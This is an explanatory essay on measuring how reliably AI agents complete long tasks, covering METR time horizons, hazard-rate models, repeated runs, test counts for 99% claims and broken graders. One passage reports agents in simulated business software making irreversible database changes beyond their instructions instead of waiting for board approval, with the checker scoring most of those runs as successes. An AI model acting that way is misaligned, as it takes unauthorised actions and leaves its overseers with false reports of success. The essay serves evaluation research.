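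Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The forum user tdo (2025) noted at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, that METR had reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months earlier. The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 is mainly strong on longer tasks. The two models' fitted curves cross at about 21 minutes, so if both curves are right, GPT-5 is more reliable than Opus 4.5 on tasks that take people less time than that.

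That could be true, but the two-parameter fit could also produce the crossing by itself. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 20% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is as far above its 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is below it. This puts the 20% horizon at about 52 hours, while the longest task in the original suite took 30. Only 14 tasks in that suite took eight hours or more, so a few lucky successes on them could flatten the curve and lower the estimated success rate on half-hour tasks.

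METR's post recommends a more flexible curve for anyone who wants to measure higher success rates and has enough tasks. The curve would still fall as tasks got longer, but its upper end could move without its lower end. METR has not used one, partly because it had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and partly because the 80% horizon began as a check on the main result. Meanwhile, an evaluator concerned with precision can check the share of short tasks a model completed. In the invented example, that share would have shown that the new model had not become less reliable.

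### Horizons in 2026

METR's January update increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes. Estimates for other models changed more, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and falling by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although the models themselves had not changed. METR attributes these changes mostly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

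The software that runs the tests also affects the estimate. When METR switched from its own system to one from the UK AI Security Institute and kept the original tasks, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures are no longer current. Differences of this size matter a great deal when judging whether a particular model has passed a fixed limit, though they hardly affect the overall trend, in which horizons have grown from seconds to hours.

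As models improved, the longest tasks were no longer hard enough to measure them reliably. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of the model's limits. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

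The critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responded that Mythos had exceeded the chart's range only at an arbitrary 50% success rate, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. Many tasks in the suite can still reveal whether a model is 80% reliable, but METR's curve uses all the tasks together, so a shortage of very hard ones makes the 80% horizon uncertain as well. Marcus also objected that a chart based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. This is largely right for harms that require precision, though an attacker who can retry may need only 50%.

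The next table lists the two horizons for four models, along with what the formula implies. The Mythos figures are the 16 hours that Marcus cites and the 80% horizon of 4 hours that Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR measured the first three models on its original suite and Mythos on the enlarged one.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied β | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
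|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 | 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | about 16 h | about 4 h | 1.0 | 10 minutes |

The 50% and 80% horizons rise from each model to the next, while the extrapolated 99% horizon falls twice and then jumps to more than 80 times its previous value. This pattern is weak evidence that models became less reliable twice and then improved sharply. If the true 50% horizon for Mythos were 24 hours instead of 16 and the 80% horizon stayed at 4 hours, the extrapolated 99% horizon would drop from 10 minutes to about 4. The model would appear less reliable on short tasks because it did better on long ones, which is the effect METR warned about.

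METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the published ones. The 2025 study supports this, since its 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 207 and 204 days respectively. Under the formula, the ratio between horizons depends only on β, so they all grow at the same pace as long as β stays constant. METR's expectation is therefore reasonable over many years and many models, but it is much less useful for a single new model, whose β may be 0.58 or 1.

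### The update of November 2026

METR published its next large set of results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover the abilities of publicly released models that could speed up AI research, and say in the full title that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

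Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the longest tasks recent models can finish, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are at best second-hand, since Faisal cites the news site The Information for them.

If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, its 80% horizon could be from 4 hours (with β at 0.6) to 10 hours (with β at 1). Its extrapolated 99% horizon would be between about 1 minute and 24 minutes. An evaluator who knows only the 50% horizon therefore knows very little about how the model would perform when it must almost never fail.

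The doubling time gives a rough estimate of how long higher reliability lags behind 50% reliability. With β fixed at 0.8, the 80% horizon is about 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or two and a half doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would do week-long tasks with 80% reliability about nine months after they first managed them half the time. For 99% reliability, the delay would be about two and a half years. Nobody has measured these delays, and both change if β or the pace of improvement changes. Still, they show that within a few years models may dependably complete tasks they complete only half the time today, so a low β is no reason for lasting reassurance.

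Models did worse when the work required judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America links this weakness to training that rewards models for answers a program can check, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

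The weak results on judgement matter for precision-dependent harms because, in many of them, nobody learns until late whether an early decision was right. A model could have a week-long horizon on tasks with clear answers and still choose badly at a step where no test exists. But designing a useful evaluation is a creative task with no fixed method, while a harmful procedure may already be written down, even if it is long and leaves little room for error. The results are therefore stronger evidence about harms that require new research than about harms that require following known steps exactly.

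### The same curve for real work

AI companies have begun to publish success rates from their own research, which can be used to check the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, so dividing the odds of success in the shorter group by the odds in the longer group gives $2^{\beta}$. In March the odds were 0.30 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 for the longer ones, a ratio of 2, so β was about 1. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, a ratio of 1.6, so β was about 0.66. If the typical task lies in the middle of each group on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 to 133 minutes, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

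This calculation is crude. A curve with two parameters fits any two points perfectly, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the two groups. But the pattern matches an argument by the technology commentator Ramez Naam that high reliability has improved far more slowly inside OpenAI than benchmark trends would suggest. He estimates the horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The estimates he derives on METR's scale from a general index of AI capability are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

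Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work, but part of the gap probably comes from how people measured the time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code than the programmers who maintained it. If the companies' estimates assume someone who already knows the work, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges the effect but puts it at tenfold at most, so he regards the remaining gap as larger.

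The slow growth at 80% could reflect messier work, or failures on short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length. A difference in timing does not explain it. If every human time is too long by the same factor, h is too long by that factor, but β and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stay the same. Only an error whose factor varies with task length can alter β.

OpenAI's breakdown supports the last possibility. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching the training, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a finished model to users. METR's post mentions a more awkward case from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly follow the hours of work. If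 success doesn't fall with human time, β is close to zero and the curve has no meaningful horizon.

An evaluator assessing a particular harm should therefore choose tasks that resemble those the harm would require, check that success on them falls as the time humans need increases, and then draw the curve from them. For a long laboratory procedure, the evaluator would use harmless laboratory procedures of different lengths. METR's curve comes mostly from software tasks, so both its horizon and its slope could be wrong for laboratory work.

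## Telling unreliable agents from uneven ones with repeated runs

A success curve averages over all tasks of a given length, so two different kinds of agent can both score 50%. An *uneven* agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. An *unreliable* agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. One run per task can't distinguish them, but four runs per task can.

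| | Uneven agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a single run | 50% | 50% |
| All four runs succeed (pass^4) | 50% | 6% |
| At least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) | 50% | 94% |

If a harm allows only one attempt, the unreliable agent fails half the time on any task. The uneven agent either always fails or always succeeds, depending on which half of the tasks the harmful one resembles, so an evaluator can learn very little about a particular harm from that agent's 50% average.

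### What repeated runs of the same task show

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of this length are close to the model's 50% horizon.

If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its pass^4 across all the tasks is about 35% and its pass@4 about 65%. After a success, another run of the same task succeeds 83% of the time, and after a failure only 17%. Someone who can safely rehearse a task therefore learns a great deal from a single run. Someone who keeps retrying after failures gains much less than the formula for independent attempts implies, because the agent would fail a third of the tasks however often it tried.

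METR runs each task about six times, so "every time" here means in all of those runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs slightly more than half the time. The third of tasks that GPT-5 always solved therefore probably includes some on which it isn't dependable enough for a delicate job.

Other models show the same unevenness. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). If a model's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. In the data, 83% were. Much of the apparent randomness in a success curve therefore comes from differences between tasks.

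### A constant chance of failure

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run, offers another way to read a success curve. It describes failure by the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. For AI agents, these stretches are again measured in human working time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible model, in which the hazard rate never changes. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

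$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success if the task is a chain of subtasks, any of which could end the attempt, and the agent rarely recovers from its mistakes. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving the equation for the length at which the success rate is q gives

$$t_q = h\,\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}$$

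The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon (0.32), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Their ratio, 0.25, is close enough to 0.32 that noise could explain the difference.

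Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model much worse. From its 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. At 99%, the prediction is about 4 minutes, while the logistic curve gives 7 seconds.

Uncertainty about the 50% horizon doesn't easily remove this gap. Kwa wrote in METR's post on the limits of time horizons that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But even at 1 hour 49 minutes, the bottom of METR's interval, a constant hazard rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still above the measured 27 minutes. The measured figure may be too low, however. According to a later METR note (2026), a setting in its earlier curve fits generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Both effects widen the gap, and both Opus 4.5 figures predate the correction.

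### Hazard rates that seem to fall

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here s sets the time scale and κ determines whether the hazard rate rises or falls over time. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises.

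The direction matters a lot for precision. The table shows how often an agent that completes a one-hour procedure half the time would succeed at shorter and longer versions of it.

| Hazard rate during the task | 6-minute version | 1-hour version | 2-hour version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (κ = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 35% |
| Stays constant (κ = 1) | 93% | 50% | 25% |
| Rises (κ = 2) | 99% | 50% | 6% |

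If the hazard rate rose as a task went on, the agent would be very dependable on short delicate work and nearly useless on long delicate work. If the rate fell, the agent would make errors even on short tasks but would have a fair chance of completing long ones.

Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model he tested. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models keep making random errors throughout. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but κ was not clearly related to how capable a model was.

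These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Opus 4.5 puzzled him. Its weak result at 80% had led him to expect an unusually low κ, closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. A κ of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, rather than the reported 27. Ord thought noise in the data for a single model might be responsible.

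The human estimate is a reason to be cautious about all of these fits. People in METR's data had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. With κ at 0.37, their 99% horizon would be about 0.06 seconds, which is absurd. The low κ is more likely because the data combine people of different ability, as Ord pointed out in 2025, and because METR's pay scheme encouraged some of them to give up early. Either effect would make the hazard rate appear to fall even if no individual became more dependable as a task went on.

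The data also don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve fits better. In Hamilton's comparison, each fitted better for seven models. Both curves can pass exactly through Opus 4.5's two published horizons, but the logistic curve then gives a 99% horizon of 7 seconds and the Weibull curve gives about 2.5 seconds. Ord cites a much larger gap from Hamilton's fits, where the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

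### Why one curve fits falling, constant and rising hazard rates

Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks of each length. On the other half, it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of human working time. The agent then succeeds on 75% of all one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56.25% of three-hour tasks.

The agent's hazard rate is constant on every individual task, but it appears to fall steeply if these three numbers are read as a single survival curve. The agent would seem to fail 25% of the time in the first hour, 17% of the time in the second if it gets that far, and 10% of the time in the third. The rate appears to fall because the curve mixes different tasks, and as time passes, the tasks the agent hasn't yet failed are increasingly the ones it never fails.

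Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out its consequences for METR's curve. Zhao gives each task its own difficulty, Z, so that the chance of completing task i in one run is

$$p_i = e^{-Z_i (t/s)^{k}}$$

The exponent k means the same as Hamilton's κ, but applies within a single task instead of across all tasks. Zhao proves that a logistic success curve with slope β can result from any k of at least β, given a suitable spread of difficulties. A curve with a β of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls slightly (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because all three produce exactly the same curve.

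Repeated runs can separate them. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does:

$$p_i^2 = e^{-2Z_i (t/s)^{k}} = e^{-Z_i \left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^{k}}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of completing, in one run, a task of the same difficulty that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

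With a constant hazard rate (k = 1), an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If k is 2, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a 1.4-hour task. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8, pass^2 on one-hour tasks is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. It would be 50% for a completely uneven agent, because that agent would repeat every success.

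### What METR's runs suggest

Zhao applied this method to the tens of thousands of individual runs that METR has published. None of the main analyses gave a 95% confidence interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard rate. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising one. These models were as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a task as to succeed once at a task only 18% to 35% longer. With a constant hazard rate, the second task would have to be twice as long.

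Those figures compare runs that METR started at different times. Runs launched together may fail together because of a fault in the computers they share, and that agreement would look like a rising hazard rate under Zhao's method.

The results are less clear on METR's enlarged suite. When Zhao used all tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely on the side of a rising hazard rate, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The conclusion for newer models therefore depends on METR's estimates of how long some tasks take.

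It also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs must be independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account. Zhao looked for extra agreement among runs from the same batch and found no clear sign of it, but in simulations this test detected a modest correlation at most 13% of the time. Difficulty must also vary as much among long tasks as among short ones, and METR must not have rerun tasks in a way that depended on their difficulty.

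The most important assumption is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so nobody can check this from its data. Without this assumption, a k above 1 could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

Zhao's paper is a recent single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The central formula takes only two lines to check, so readers can verify it without trusting the rest of the paper. The estimates deserve more caution. They give good reason to doubt that hazard rates fall, but only weak evidence that they rise.

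A simpler use of repeated runs avoids the question of hazard rates. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría, in a 2026 preprint, fitted curves to pass^4 and found that the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time is, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If agents were completely uneven, the two lengths would be the same. If every task of a given length were equally hard and failures were pure chance, a logistic curve with a β between 0.8 and 1 would make the pass^4 length 5 to 8 times shorter. Agents are therefore more repeatable than their success curves suggest, but far from perfectly repeatable.

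### Tasks that human time describes badly

An 80% horizon describes an average over tasks, but a harmful act is a single task. Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a model from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each agent's ability. The model can separate success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from average success over all tasks of that length. According to Zhao's summary, choosing one measure over the other changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

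The difference arises because a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the average curve. Suppose an agent almost always completes four out of five 30-minute tasks and almost never completes the fifth. Its average is about 80%, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, even though it is much more dependable than that on most tasks of that length. An evaluator who extrapolated the average curve to 99% might conclude that the agent is dependable only for seconds. That would badly underestimate the agent if the harmful task were a typical one, and overestimate it if the task were one the agent can't do.

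To test how well human time predicts difficulty at different task lengths, Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

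Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for older models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves were nearly the same. The flat stretch still matters for those models at higher success rates, because the 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at 25 and 27 minutes, lie inside it. Difficulty hardly changes with task length there, so a small change in ability can move a horizon by many minutes, and these figures are a poor basis for ranking the two models.

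### Experiments that lengthen a single task

The most direct way to test whether errors accumulate is to lengthen a single task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out a known procedure.

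All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Sinha and colleagues confirmed that accuracy fell as the task went on. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

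To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the answers in the model's record of earlier turns with correct ones or a chosen share of wrong ones. With an entirely correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. With more errors in the record, accuracy at that turn dropped, even for these models. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting earlier turns reduced it.

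Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This affects how to interpret Zhao's results, because the strongest models in METR's data also reason before answering. If they don't self-condition either, self-conditioning can't explain an apparent rise in their hazard rates, and it becomes more plausible that longer tasks are disproportionately hard. This inference is tentative because it rests on one family of models and one artificial task. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, such as shopping on a simulated website.

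They also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even large models managed no more than about six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Both models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, but GPT-5 could complete a procedure 18 times as long.

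This is the clearest demonstration that tiny differences in accuracy can decide whether a long procedure succeeds. It does not measure how accurate these models would be at anything harder than addition. A model can add the numbers in any order, so the task is less strictly sequential than most long procedures, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. The models tested are also more than a year old.

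Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined as it would if the chance of failure were the same at every step. But in the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which suggests that the chance of failure rose as the runs went on. Some of that drop may come from early mistakes that made later answers wrong.

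Shortening the record of earlier steps made Mittal's agents worse, but deleting it helped Sinha and colleagues' agents, perhaps because Mittal's agents still needed something in it. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are unreliable, because they give a 42% success rate over eight steps when the stated accuracy of 61% per step implies about 2%.

The kind of work also affects how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models three times each on 396 tasks that take people anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. They gave partial credit for completed subtasks. Average scores for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. The decline in software scores would therefore have been a poor guide to how models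 did on documents.

### Forecasting performance at 99%

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the published trend. In the October 2026 preprint *Three hazards under one horizon*, however, Mahendrakar argues that how agents fail barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

These positions are more compatible than they look, because METR's expectation is about the rate of growth and Mahendrakar's objection is about the starting point. METR's expectation requires only that the curve keep its shape, and Hamilton's finding that κ has changed little as models improved supports that assumption. Nobody knows the starting point, and for Opus 4.5 the three kinds of curve put the 99% horizon anywhere from 2.5 seconds to about 4 minutes.

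If horizons double every 3.6 months, then by these estimates 99% reliability on tasks of a given length would come about two to four years after 50% reliability. METR and Mahendrakar could both be right, and a policymaker would still not know whether to prepare for a dependable system in two years or in four. The growth rate adds further uncertainty. Moss found that four growth curves fit METR's existing data equally well but lead to different forecasts.

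Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish the distribution of success rates across tasks. For harms that depend on precision, this distribution is more useful than another time-horizon estimate because it shows how many tasks an agent completes every time. Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors.

For example, an evaluator could have an agent direct the first five, ten and twenty steps of a harmless laboratory procedure many times each, then repeat some of the runs with a false reading at step three. If success fell faster between ten and twenty steps than a constant chance of failure per step would predict, the later steps might simply be harder. The evaluator could check this by having the agent start from step eleven with a correct record of the first ten. The runs with the false reading would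 show how often the agent notices an error before it ruins the sample.

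## How many tests a claim of very high or very low success needs

Six successes in six runs are too few to show that an agent is dependable. To find out whether a system almost never fails, or almost never succeeds, an evaluator has to measure how often a rare event happens, which can take hundreds of tests.

### Showing that a system almost never fails

As with the steps of a long job, a system that succeeds on each independent test with probability q passes n tests in a row with probability $q^n$. Twenty successes prove little, because many systems below 99% would also produce them fairly often. The evaluator needs a run of successes so long that a system below 99% would rarely produce it. For 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

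$$0.99^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The claim therefore takes 299 successes and no failure. A single failure raises the requirement a great deal, as the table shows.

| Claimed success rate | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| at least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| at least 99% | 299 | 473 |
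| at least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A shortcut, the *rule of three*, gives nearly the same answers. After n tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A system with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass all 299 tests only 22% of the time. When testing for danger, it would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a system is less than 99% reliable just because the tests did not show 99% reliability.

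Refuting a claim of high reliability takes far fewer runs than supporting one. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has less than a 5% chance of failing at all in five runs, so one failure in five planned runs is enough to reject the 99% claim with 95% confidence. This holds only if the system itself caused the failure and the evaluator had brought out its best performance.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, almost exactly the number the zero-failure rule gives. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. The tasks must be diverse because 300 similar ones could all leave out whatever would make the model fail in actual use.

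METR also explains that tasks for a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long people take. If someone spends five extra seconds reading the instructions for a 20-second task, the task takes a quarter longer. METR adds that the results would be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks.

### Why repeated runs do not replace new tasks

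An evaluator with only 50 tasks could run each one six times to get 300 results, but these would give less information than results from 300 different tasks, because an agent that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again.

The *within-task correlation*, ρ, measures how much less. It is 0 if one run of a task does not help to predict the next, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. If a single result has variance σ², the average of m runs of one task has variance

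$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent runs, the variance would be σ²/m. The bracket shows how much the correlation inflates it, so dividing the total number of runs by the bracket gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. This is the *effective sample size*. For 50 tasks, six runs each and a correlation of 0.8,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{50 \times 6}{1+5 \times 0.8} = \frac{300}{5} = 60$$

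If all 300 runs succeeded, the evaluator could therefore claim a success rate of about 95% rather than 99%. More runs per task would hardly help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 50/0.8, or 62.5. The calculation is approximate, and the evaluator has to take the value of ρ from other tests, because the results contain no information about it when every run succeeds.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. With six runs on each of 50 tasks, a correlation of 0.30 would give an effective sample size of about 119, and 0.77 would give about 62. GPT-5 had the higher correlation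 at all three levels of difficulty. If other strong models are similar, repeating tasks adds less information when testing the more capable models, which are evaluators' main concern.

Mustahsan and colleagues also show that, with 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. They assume that results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs of one task. This implies a correlation of 0.83 between runs of the same task, which is higher than any they report for GAIA. But even at 0.30 the reduction would be about 61%, so the advice to prefer new tasks does not depend on that assumption. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, likewise warns that analyses which ignore how runs are grouped within tasks, and tasks within subject areas, can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

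The points above apply to claims about a class of tasks. If the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can carry out one particular procedure 99% of the time, 299 successful runs of that procedure are the right evidence, and other tasks are irrelevant. This case matters because a precision-dependent harm may consist of a single known procedure. The claim would still cover only the harmless substitute that the evaluator tested. Evaluators also need repeated runs to tell an unreliable agent from an uneven one and, through pass^k, to learn about hazard rates.

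### How broken tasks hide high reliability

Some tasks in any large test set have a wrong answer key, a faulty grader or instructions that nobody could follow. This *label noise* hardly matters when a model succeeds half the time, but it can swamp a measurement near 100%. If a share b of the tasks is broken so that correct work always fails, a system with a true success rate of q will appear to have a rate of

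$$q_{\text{measured}} = (1-b)\,q$$

If 2% of tasks are broken, a perfect system scores 98%. METR points out that every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero, since no model could reach 99% at any task length. A system that truly succeeds 99% of the time would score 97%, making its measured failure rate three times its true rate.

METR says that label noise must be far below 1%. Under the zero-failure rule, if 2% of tasks are broken, a perfect system would get through 299 tasks without a recorded failure only about once in 400 tries. For it to have a 90% chance, no more than about one task in 2,800 could be broken.

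Ordinary benchmarks are far less clean than this. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revisited benchmarks that developers considered solved because leading models scored well on them. For most of these, the majority of the models' recorded errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. Almost every model still made mistakes on the cleaned version of almost every benchmark, apart from some very simple arithmetic sets. A score that stops rising at 97% could therefore mean that the remaining tasks are broken, that the model still makes simple mistakes, or both.

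Graders can also pass work that should fail. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested agents in simulated business software and compared the whole database before and after each run to find irreversible changes outside the agent's instructions. One task required the agent to stop until a board approved a change. Three models that Khurdi kept out of the design phase caused damage on this task in 20 runs, and the simulator's checker recorded 18 of those runs as successes. The checker covered only the database entries the task was about, and the agents had altered others.

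An evaluator can read every failed run when there are few of them. A score of 97% on 300 tasks, for example, leaves nine failures. But checking only the failures can only raise the score, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of the successes. The evaluator can also ask experts to attempt the tasks as carefully as they can. If the model and the experts both score no higher than 95%, the tasks are probably flawed.

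### When no run succeeds

The same reasoning puts an upper limit on a success rate that an evaluator has never observed. If the true rate is p, then n runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

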